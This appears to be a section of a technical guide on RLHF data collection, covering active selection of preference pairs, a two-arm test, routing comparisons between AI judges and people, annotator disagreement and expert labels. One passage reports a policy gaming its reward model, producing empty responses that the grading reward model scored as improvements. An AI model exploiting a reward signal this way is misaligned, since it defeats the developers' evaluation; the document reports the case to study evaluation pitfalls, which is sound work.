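The difference persisted over three rounds of training with 5,000 labels each. The model trained on small-margin pairs improved in every round, while the model trained on random pairs improved for one or two rounds and then got worse.

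Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with ten runs per rule. Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement or by entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Choosing clips to cover the range of behaviour worked no better than random choice and slowed the process down. In one version of the test, the simulated annotator could declare a tie. The robot still walked better under the disagreement and entropy rules, even though they drew more ties, which seem to waste labels. Lee and colleagues tried these rules on only one task, and elsewhere the value of disagreement has varied a lot from task to task.

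### Trials that found little or no gain

In the first large study of the method, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that selecting by disagreement helped on about three quarters of tasks.

Gleave and Irving then tried the idea on language, using an existing set of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with the labels hidden. At each step the method drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one it rated most informative and looked up its label, until it had 4,096 labels. They tested three selection rules: the entropy of the prediction, the variance among an ensemble of reward models, and a form of Thompson sampling that picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the comparison it scores highest.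 Over five runs each, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The same was true after 1,024 labels, and on a separate set of news summaries.

To find out why, they replaced the people with a reward model trained on the full dataset, which let them calculate exactly how wrong each prediction was. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too alike, because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

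The experiment left little room for a gain to show, though. A reward model of the same size (417 million parameters) agreed with people on only about 62% of comparisons even after training on the whole dataset, which had more than 20 times as many labels. That is only 12 points above chance, and a selection rule that doubled the value of each label might have added just a point or two.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest negative result. It tested Muldrew and colleagues' large-margin rule with an online form of DPO, on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of task and several judges. Each judge both supplied the labels and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point. The table counts the combinations of model, task and judge in which each method had the higher average win rate over three runs.

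| Judge | Random ahead | Selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 4 | 5 |
| Models from the GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But with the GPT-5 models, which are probably the best judges of the four, random selection won every time, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

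Selection did seem to prevent some serious damage. Oh and colleagues also gave each trained model seven standard tests to see whether preference training had harmed its knowledge or reasoning. After training on the harmlessness task, average accuracy on these tests fell by more than five points in four of the twelve combinations with random pairs and in none with selection. These drops usually came from one run in three going badly wrong. After training on general instructions, drops this large occurred three times with each method, so selection does not reliably prevent them.

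The rule also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training, at 181 seconds rather than 9. The extra time matters a lot when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but much less with human labels, because three minutes on one GPU costs less than paying people to read a batch of responses.

Zhou and Biyik give the most direct comparison of simulated and human labels. They tested five methods of estimating uncertainty on twelve control tasks, using either random comparisons or those with the highest information gain. Each run had eight starting labels and 60 more from a program. Selecting by information gain significantly improved three of the five methods, most of all an ensemble of five reward models. It did not help dropout, and the gain for their own method, a Kalman filter, was too small to distinguish from chance.

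Their results also show that the choice of learning method can matter more than the choice of comparisons. On their measure of how quickly the reward model learned, targeted selection raised the ensemble's score by 0.12, but the Kalman filter with random comparisons scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected ones.

When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowd workers, no method did better with selection than without it. None of the methods fitted these labels well either way, probably because the workers' preferences differed, so the test shows only that selection did not correct the poor fit.

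### Why the results conflict

| Trial | Compared with | Rule | Candidates | Updates | Labels from | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline labels | Disagreement | 16 responses from the current policy | Every 64 labels | Reward model | Win rate, same reward model | A tenth of the labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs | Widest plausible gap | Responses from 30 models | Reward model after each batch, policy once | AI judge | Benchmarks | As little as a sixth of the labels |
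| Yang and colleagues | Random pairs | Smallest margin | 8 responses from the current policy | Every 5,000 labels | Reward model | Win rate, two judges | Better |
| Lee and colleagues | Random clips | Disagreement or entropy | The agent's stored behaviour | Each labelling session | Program | True reward | Better on the one task tested |
| Christiano and colleagues | Random clips | Disagreement | The agent's behaviour | Throughout training | Program | True reward | Better on most tasks, worse on some |
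| Gleave and Irving | Random pairs | Entropy, variance, Thompson | 16 existing pairs at a time | As labels arrive | People | Agreement with people | No significant gain |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs | Unpredictable prompts, largest margin | Several responses from the current policy | After each batch | Reward models, AI judges | Win rate, same judge | No consistent gain |
| Zhou and Biyik | Random clips | Information gain | 150,000 stored pairs | Every label | Program, then people | Fit to unseen labels | Better for three methods of five, none with people |

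Differences in the selection rules and candidate responses explain some of the conflicting results. Oh and colleagues selected pairs with large margins from one policy's responses and found no benefit. Yang and colleagues did the same in a similar setting and found it worse than random selection, so the two studies agree that large margins don't help there. Selecting for large margins worked for Melikidze and colleagues, but their candidates came from thirty models of very different ability, so the margins usually reflected real differences in quality.

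Yang and colleagues also point out that Muldrew and colleagues' rule assumes a base model and very few labels. The developer in the running example starts with a model that already follows instructions, so small margins or disagreement are better selection criteria to try.

The headline numbers also measure different things. The "tenth of the labels" figure is relative to labeling outputs from a policy that never changes, so a developer who already works in rounds has part of that benefit. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on exploration reported gains of two to five times.

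Gleave and Irving measured only the reward model's accuracy, while Oh and colleagues measured only the policy. The results from thirty models show that the same labels can be good for one and bad for the other.

It is hard to say why disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues but not for Gleave and Irving, since both used ensembles that shared a pretrained model. Asghari and colleagues had the advantage of 100 heads, with randomised prior functions to keep them diverse, and a language model about 20 times as large. They could also choose among 120 pairs of fresh responses to each prompt instead of 16 existing comparisons. Gleave and Irving warn that a fixed pool may understate what selection can do, because comparisons between new responses can be more informative. But the source of the labels also changed, and neither experiment can show how much of the difference in results is due to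 that.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

All four trials that clearly favoured targeted selection used simulated annotators. Only two trials selected among human labels. Neither found a gain, but each had a weakness that could have hidden a real benefit. Still, there are good reasons to expect targeted selection to look better in simulation than with people.

A fixed reward model used as a simulated annotator tends to label a near-tie the same way every time, so that label can still help train the policy to match the reward model's preferences. Human labels are less consistent. If 60% of people would choose response A, one person's answer carries only 0.03 bits of information about which response the majority prefers. If 90% would choose A, it carries 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much. Rules that select near-ties, such as Yang and colleagues', would therefore lose much more of their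 value with human labels than random selection would.

Adding random errors to simulated labels makes the simulation only a little more realistic. Asghari and colleagues drew each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so their simulated annotator was inconsistent about close pairs, but in exactly the way the reward model assumes. Zhou and Biyik made 5–15% of their simulated labels wrong and still found gains for three methods, but those gains vanished with real people, so random mistakes were probably not the problem. Lasting differences between people are harder to learn from, and an ensemble-based method may treat them as uncertainty that more labels would reduce, and so keep requesting labels.

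Lee and colleagues built simulated annotators with more humanlike faults. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another gives most weight to the end of each clip, and another skips the pair when neither clip shows anything useful. The two learning methods they tested often did badly when the annotator gave wrong answers. Letting the annotator skip a pair or call a tie sometimes led to better results than using an annotator who was always right. A developer could let people mark a pair as too close to call.

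A simulated annotator also takes no longer to label a hard pair than an easy one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every label as equally expensive. Human annotators may spend longer comparing two long and nearly equal answers, and their attention may slip.

The most serious problem arises when the simulated annotator also grades the result. Oh and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to be harmless, using the Beaver reward model as both annotator and grader. Responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty by step 300, and all of them were by step 500. By then, the reward model scored the policy above its starting point more than 70% of the time. Empty responses are harmless, but no human annotator would have considered them an improvement.

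Yang and colleagues guarded against this by having GPT-4 judge the policies as well. Asghari and colleagues used their simulated annotator both to supply preference labels and to judge the final policy. They argue that the annotator is far larger than the policy, so its choices, like human choices, are too complex for the policy to imitate easily. This makes it a better stand-in for people than most, but people might still disagree with its evaluation of the final policy.

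Simulations are still useful for ruling out selection rules. Researchers can run the same experiment ten times and measure the true reward exactly, which nobody can do with people. If a rule cannot beat random choice with a tireless and consistent simulated annotator, it is unlikely to do so with a human one, though a rule that succeeds in simulation still needs a trial with human labels.

### A two-arm test

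A developer can run that trial within the existing budget if it happens early. The design follows Gleave and Irving, who gave every selection rule the same pool, number of labels and test data. In the running example, the first round's 5,400 random labels and 1,800 disagreement labels are enough for both arms and a test set.

1. **Start at random.** People label 600 random pairs, and the developer trains an ensemble of reward models on them.
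2. **Fill the targeted arm.** The ensemble picks 1,800 pairs in three batches of 600, and the developer retrains it after each batch.
3. **Fill the random arm.** The developer draws 1,800 pairs at random from the same pool. Annotators see both kinds of pair mixed together and do not know which is which.
4. **Train two reward models.** Each learns from the 600 starting labels and the 1,800 labels in one arm, with the same settings. Repeating this with several random starting points shows how much of any difference is luck.
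5. **Compare them.** People label the remaining 3,000 random pairs, and the developer counts how often each reward model agrees with them.

After the test, all 7,200 labels go into training the round's reward model, so the test uses up none of them. The separate audit sample is not used for training.

Both reward models have to face the same random test pairs, because the targeted arm's own pairs are harder.

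The test can detect only a large advantage. If the two reward models give different answers on a fifth of the 3,000 test pairs, the difference between their agreement rates has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If doubling the number of labels adds two points of agreement, as in earlier examples, the chances of detecting an advantage are as follows.

| Value of one targeted label | Expected lead | Chance of detecting it |
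|---|---|---|
| 1.5 random labels | 0.9 points | 20% |
| 2 random labels | 1.6 points | 50% |
| 3 random labels | 2.6 points | 90% |
| 5 random labels | 4.0 points | Over 99% |

A tie therefore rules out the largest benefits claimed for selection, but not a modest one. Running the test in a later round would make it almost useless. In round two, the developer adds 720 labels chosen by disagreement to the 7,200 from round one. Even if each were as useful as two random labels, they would beat 720 random labels by only about a quarter of a point.

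The arms should have the same number of labels, but one may take longer to label than the other. If a random pair takes a minute to judge and a targeted one takes 90 seconds, then 1,200 targeted labels take as long as 1,800 random ones, and each targeted label would have to be as useful as 1.5 random ones to make up for the extra time. The developer should record the time spent on each pair and have a second person judge about a hundred pairs from each arm. If people agree much less often on the targeted pairs, the selection rule is probably picking near-ties.

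It also makes sense to remove pairs whose two responses mean the same thing before drawing either arm from the pool. Otherwise, targeted selection may beat random selection only because it avoids those pairs, which a much simpler filter could do.

A better reward model does not always lead to a better policy, so a developer with enough computing power should also train a policy with each reward model. People then compare the two policies' responses in the same kind of blind test used between rounds. Each arm needs more than one run because, in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the same method could succeed in two runs and collapse in the third. If the only run were the one that collapsed, the other method would look better. With three runs per arm, the developer can spread 500 human comparisons over three pairs of policies.

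This second test matters most for off-distribution pairs. Suppose padded answers make up 1% of the random test pairs, and one reward model has learned to mark them down while the other still favours them. The model that marks them down can gain at most one percentage point of agreement, too little for the first test to detect. But the other model's policy may soon write padded answers to a third of all prompts, and people will notice the difference at once.

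If the targeted arm wins clearly, the developer can keep or raise the share of labels planned for pairs chosen by disagreement in later rounds. If the arms tie, those labels are better used on random pairs, which need no ensemble and can also serve as test data. The result may not hold for the whole project, because as the policy's responses become more alike, a larger share of random pairs may be near-duplicates, and targeted selection could start to help. The developer can roughly check for this by training small reward models from scratch on equal numbers of random and targeted labels from each later round and pooling the results over rounds.

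## Who should answer each comparison

After choosing the comparisons, the developer must decide whether an AI judge, one person, several people or an expert should answer each one. AI labels cost much less than human ones, so developers usually have an AI judge answer the easy comparisons and people answer the rest. This works only if the developer can tell which comparisons the AI judge gets wrong.

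### Routing comparisons to people

*RLTHF* looks for the machine's mistakes with a reward model trained on the machine's own labels.

1. **Label everything by machine.** GPT-4o reads a short description of the task and the criteria, then picks a winner in every pair.
2. **Train a reward model on those labels.** The reward model learns the patterns that hold across most of them.
3. **Rank the pairs by margin.** The margin is the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern.
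4. **Flip the worst labels.** A strongly negative margin probably means a plain mistake. If AI labels count as trustworthy above a margin of 3, the method reverses those below −3 without asking anyone.
5. **Ask people about the next worst.** People label a batch of pairs starting just above the flipped ones.
6. **Retrain on cleaner data.** The next reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels with large margins. The method leaves out the doubtful ones in between.

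The cycle then restarts from step 3 on a quarter of the dataset, and the last reward model labels all of it.

Repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI labels were both essential. In a test on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as first labeller, five cycles raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%, and five cycles with no human labels reached 75.7%.

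*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines machine and outside labels on maths and physics problems. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the winner, and one with the rarest becomes the loser. The method treats the pair as confident if at least four or five of the eight solutions agree. Each round has 300 outside labels. Half go to the problems with the least agreement, and the rest go to the confident cases least like the problems on which earlier labels confirmed the policy's answer. The policy then trains on the checked pairs and the other confident ones. It also writes new problems like those it has been shown to solve.

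A developer can also learn the routing from data, which is the approach of *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025). People answer selected comparisons, and AI labels cover the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this design and use other models to predict where the AI labels are wrong. Let $p$ be the labelling model's probability that the first response wins, and $\mu$ the average probability from three other models. The expected squared error of the AI label is then

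$$\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2$$

| Labelling model | Average of the other models | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.54 |

A confident label that the other models reject therefore has priority over a pair on which every model is unsure.

The three methods with reported results differ in how many labels they take from the "human" and in who plays that part.

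| Method | Human share | Who played the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* | 6–7% of the dataset | Stored human labels, 20–25% of them flipped by a reward model | Reward model accuracy of 88–90%, up from 75–79% for GPT-4o |
| Xu and colleagues | 17–35% of each round's training pairs | GPT-5 with the correct answers | 43.6% on school maths after four rounds, against 34.6% with random selection |
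| Ding and colleagues | 20% of comparisons | Recorded preferences of simulated people | 75–86% of the gap between all-AI and all-true labels closed |

None of these experiments collected new labels from people while it ran. *RLTHF* is a particular concern because, before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions. That removed many of the answers a reward model cannot predict, which real annotators will keep giving. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, a policy trained on the method's labels beat its starting point 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the full set of flipped labels and 51.0% for the original human ones. The human share of 6% is also larger than it sounds, since 6% of 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700 labels, more than half the training budget in the running example.

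In the experiment on school maths, most of the gain came from extra machine-labelled data. With selection alone, without its own labels or new problems, the policy reached 36.4%. A weak policy's own labels can also do harm. On competition maths, the same Llama 3 8B model scored 8.5% after the first round, compared with 11.4% with random selection, probably because too many of its labels were wrong.

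Liu and colleagues at Skywork had people fully verify fewer than 500,000 preference pairs and used an automatic process to curate tens of millions more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This supports careful curation over volume, but it does not show how much the human labels contributed.

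### When the machine is confident and wrong

Each of these methods keeps AI labels that look reliable, which is safe only if confident labels are usually right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many are wrong in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems, using each model's most common answer as the correct one. Scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Label accuracy had started to decline before scores fell, because each wrong label made the model more likely to repeat the mistake and label it correct again. When they removed the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable.

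They then replaced a fifth of the machine's labels with true answers. The table shows average scores on six maths tests.

| Labels used in training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, on the most uncertain problems | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 37.1% | 43.6% |
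| True labels only | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True labels on random or uncertain problems hardly helped while the wrong labels on other problems stayed in the data. Training on the chosen true labels without any machine labels gave better results.

CARE, the researchers' own method, uses a small classifier to predict which machine labels are correct. It keeps only the labels rated most reliable, which covered a quarter of the problems in the best setting for the 4B model. It then requests true labels for the remaining problems where a correction would change training most, and discards the others. Suppose five of eight solutions share a wrong answer. If two of the others are right, the true label moves the reward from the five to the two. If none is right, the true label gives every solution the same reward, so it only removes a bad training signal. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the correction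 changes training nearly twice as much in the first case.

These labels were answers to maths problems, so the effect may be smaller or slower with preferences. The practical lesson probably still applies, because *RLTHF* and Xu and colleagues also discard labels that are neither trustworthy nor checked.

Asking the same model again doesn't expose confident mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers per question for a large set of trivia and science questions. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but they repeated the same wrong answer every time at least as often as smaller models did. A detector based on how much the answers varied gave varying errors a higher error score than correct answers 82–92% of the time. For repeated errors, the figure was 36–54%, about what guessing would give.

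A different model is a better check than asking the same model again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A developer could therefore run a second judge from another model family and send people the pairs on which the two judges differ. Distance from confirmed examples also helps find confident errors. In the last round of Xu and colleagues' experiment, 83–87% of the confident answers chosen by distance were wrong, compared with 70–74% of those chosen for having the least agreement.

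Both checks can miss a mistake that many models share. Two judges may know different facts and still both prefer long answers, much as separately pretrained reward models all rewarded lists. To find such mistakes, people have to review a random sample of the cases where the judges are confident.

### One round with an AI judge

Round two of the running example has 24,000 candidate pairs and 2,400 human labels. Suppose an AI judge labels every pair and is confident about 19,200 of them, where its usual rate of agreement with people is 80%.

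If all 2,400 human labels went to the uncertain pairs, the judge alone would label the other four fifths of the pool for training. If its agreement with people on those pairs fell to 70%, training would include another 1,920 labels that people would reject. The audit would probably reveal the fall, but only after the policy had trained on those labels, and it wouldn't provide training labels to correct them.

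Dividing the labels as suggested earlier avoids this. For simplicity, the table assumes that the reward models disagree only where the judge is uncertain, and that the judge is confident about all off-distribution pairs.

| | Judge confident | Judge uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 19,200 | 4,800 | 24,000 |
| Human labels, random | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Human labels, ensemble disagreement | 0 | 720 | 720 |
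| Human labels, off-distribution | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| AI labels kept | 17,760 | 0 | 17,760 |
| Pairs left out | 0 | 3,840 | 3,840 |

People supply 12% of the training labels. The 960 random labels on confident pairs measure the judge's agreement there to within about 2.5 points before training starts. They can also show where its errors are concentrated. Suppose padded answers appear in 5% of the confident pairs and the judge is wrong on 60% of those. About 48 of the random labels will be on those pairs, and people will reject the judge's choice in about 29 of them, when 10 would be normal. The developer should then remove the judge's other 900 or so labels on padded answers, because 48 human labels would not outweigh them.

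Xu and colleagues give a way to estimate what AI labels are worth. If a label is wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, it carries at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

times as much information as a correct one. With 20% errors this is 0.36, so the 17,760 AI labels would be worth up to about 6,400 correct labels. By the same formula, a person who gives the majority's answer 80% of the time is no better than the judge. But the formula assumes random errors. Different people's slips tend to cancel out, while the judge makes the same mistake on every padded answer, and more of its labels only teach that mistake more firmly. This is why some of the human labels belong on pairs where the judge seems not to need help.

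### Pairs on which people disagree

Sending uncertain pairs to people assumes that people can settle them. Selection rules that favor small margins will pick many pairs that people answer slowly and disagree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, allowing several causes per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
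|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in style | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 53 words and the other had 356, and both lengths are reasonable. Annotators strongly disagreed on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, with some clearly preferring one response and others clearly preferring the other.

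Reward models' scores tend not to show when annotators are split. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, an earlier Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed.

Part of the problem is that developers often reduce several votes to the majority's choice. They can instead train on the split. If two of three people prefer response A, and the reward model gives A a probability $p$ of winning, the loss becomes

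$$-\tfrac23\ln p-\tfrac13\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 67%, whereas a majority label would push $p$ towards 100%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared split votes with majority labels. For a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref, split votes lowered accuracy on one benchmark (71.7% against 75.9%) and raised it on another (59.3% against 57.1%). They also made the predicted probabilities more accurate on the second benchmark, with a mean squared error of 0.236 against 0.295. Split votes helped more clearly when the reward models were used to train a policy. Overoptimisation soon lowered the policy's quality with majority labels, but was less of a problem with split votes. The researchers measured quality with a larger reward model instead of human judgments.

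An even split can mean that nobody cares or that two groups care strongly, and a single score cannot tell these apart. Fang and colleagues therefore give each response an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, so that the probability that response 1 wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the spread. The researchers fix the scale with two coarse ratings of single responses, which record whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. Accuracy on the first benchmark rose to 78–82%. The ratings came from a strong outside reward model or from AI judges, however, so some of the gain may be knowledge borrowed from those models.

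The spread of people's scores helps in choosing safe responses. Suppose response A has an average of 2 and a spread of 2, while response B has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5. A has the higher average, but a fifth of people would score it below about 0.3, compared with about 1.1 for B. In the researchers' tests, picking responses by a low percentile like this one gave better results than picking by a higher one.

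### Three labels on one pair, or one on each of three

Split votes require several labels on the same pair, and these come out of the same budget as labels on new pairs. Let $q$ be the chance that one person gives the majority's answer. The vote of three people matches the majority with probability

$$3q^2-2q^3$$

so three people who are each right 70% of the time are right together 78% of the time. The formula for noisy labels turns these probabilities into information, with 1 for a label that is always right.

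| Chance that one person gives the majority's answer | Three pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of three | How many times as important the pair must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 5.1 |

If all pairs are equally important, labelling three different pairs is always better than labelling one pair three times. The last column shows how much more important a pair must be for three labels on it to be worth more. At 70%, it must be at least twice as important as each of the two pairs that would go unlabelled. This might be true of the first few medical questions a product receives, when there are no similar pairs to label instead.

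Collecting several labels per pair is also worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because a specialist has to write each one. If labelers are right 70% of the time, three labels per pair are a better use of money than one once a prompt costs about as much as a label. If they are right 90% of the time, a prompt has to cost about four times as much as a label.

The calculation counts only the majority's choice. A developer who trains on all three votes loses less information and also learns how divided people are, which a developer can't learn from one label per comparison. That is a good reason to collect repeated labels on a small random sample, even when every prompt is cheap.

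The developer can collect a third label only when the first two people disagree, since it cannot change the majority if they agree. When each person gives the majority's answer 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of pairs, so this rule needs an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3. It leaves the size of the majority unknown when the first two agree, so it is unsuitable if the developer also wants to measure how divided people are.

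The developer should decide which pairs to repeat before seeing any answers. If they ask for a second opinion only when the first person contradicts the reward model, they correct human mistakes that contradict the model but not those that agree with it. This biases the labels towards what the model predicts.

### Ties, skipped pairs and time

A person who must choose between two equal responses gives a nearly random answer. It would take about 96 forced choices to establish, to within 10 percentage points, that people are split evenly on a pair. If everyone finds the responses equal, a few "no preference" answers show much the same thing. The developer can count each one as half a vote for each response, which trains the reward model towards a 50% prediction.

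People comparing responses should be able to answer "no preference" or "I can't judge this" separately. "No preference" is information about the responses, but "I can't judge this" may only mean that the question is too technical for that person. Training on it as a tie would teach the reward model, for example, that a correct proof and a flawed one are equally good. Pairs that people can't judge should go to an expert or stay out of training. Since either answer is a quick way to finish a hard comparison, the developer can mix in some pairs with a clear winner and check who gives these answers there too.

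Hard pairs take longer to label, even when the price per label is fixed. In Liu and colleagues' figures for Skywork, the slowest comparisons took thirty times as long as the quickest, but the most expensive cost only seven times as much as the cheapest. If the slowest pairs were the most expensive and the quickest were the cheapest, the rates would be $8.40 an hour for the slowest and $36 for the quickest. At rates like these, annotators paid per label would have a reason to rush the pairs that most need care. Paying for time, or paying more for longer pairs, removes some of that pressure.

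Selection rules should also account for labeling time. Suppose one pair has an expected information gain of 0.32 bits and takes four minutes, and another has a gain of 0.15 bits and takes one minute. The second pair gives less than half as much information per label but almost twice as much per minute. A developer can predict how long a pair will take from the length of its responses and the times recorded in a pilot.

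### When to pay for an expert

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common way to model annotators' reliability. Each annotator has a parameter $\beta$, and the probability of preferring response 1 is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(r_1-r_2)\big)$$

An annotator with a higher $\beta$ makes choices that follow the true scores more closely. Under this model, a label's information about the score difference is $\beta^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the annotator's probability of choosing the better response. Suppose a typical crowd worker has a $\beta$ of 1 and an expert has a $\beta$ of 2.

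| True score difference | Crowd worker picks the better response | Expert picks the better response | Crowd labels that one expert label replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.2 |

An expert who charges three times as much is therefore worth the money only on pairs that differ by less than about 0.6. On the easiest pairs, the expert's answer is so predictable that it reveals little about the size of the difference. If the developer only needs to know which response is better, an expert label is always at least as informative as a crowd label, but it is hardly worth paying extra for one on an easy pair.

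A person's reliability can vary by topic. A doctor can spot a wrong dose, for example, but has no special authority on whether an answer should use bullet points. The survey describes methods that let $\beta$ vary with the kind of prompt and choose the comparison and the annotator together. In Zhang and colleagues' data, errors in a response played a part in only 14–24% of the disagreements, so using experts would probably leave most disagreements unresolved.

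Disagreement among crowd workers is also an unreliable way to find the pairs that need an expert, since the same confident but false explanation may convince them all. The developer can have an expert check a random sample of medical or legal pairs on which the crowd agreed. If the expert overturns many of those labels, the whole topic needs expert labels. None of the routing experiments above tested real experts against crowd workers, so the developer has to measure each group's price and reliability in a pilot.

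### Whose preferences count

If annotators differ because they value different things, the developer has to decide whose preferences the training should follow. The survey's options are to average everyone's preferences, follow one group's, train a separate reward model for each person, or use a compromise designed to be robust.

Averaging can serve some people badly. Ding and colleagues measure how well the labels represent a person by a score $U$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. They construct cases in which a budget is large enough to meet the needs of two groups, yet the plan with the highest average $U$ leaves one group with almost nothing. Their own rule counts a correction for more when it helps someone whom the AI labels represent poorly. In their main setting, the priority of a label is roughly

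$$\text{expected error}\times w\times(U+0.5)^{-6}$$

where $w$ is higher for people the developer has decided to favour. For the same expected error, a person with a $U$ of 0.7 gets 2.5 times the priority of a person with a $U$ of 0.9. If the first person also belongs to a group with double weight, the ratio is 5.

The 75–86% result in the earlier table comes from this setting. The preferences were synthetic, and each label was tied to a person's profile, so the policy could learn to answer different people differently. A policy that gets no information about its user has to give everyone the same kind of answer, so better labels for a minority may change little.

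Some disagreements are better settled by a written rule than by a vote. If people disagree about whether a request is ambiguous, a developer may decide that the model should always ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to mark models down for asking, and for refusing unsafe requests on which people were divided. An AI judge should therefore label pairs covered by such a rule only if its instructions include the rule.

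For the rest, the developer needs to know who gave each answer. In round two, a group that makes up 10% of users would supply about 120 of the 1,200 random labels if the annotators matched the users. With 120 labels, the developer could measure the reward model's agreement with that group only to within about 8 points, and would miss a smaller gap unless it recruited more people from the group or pooled several rounds. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority would make the agreement rate look better but might also remove most of the group's answers.
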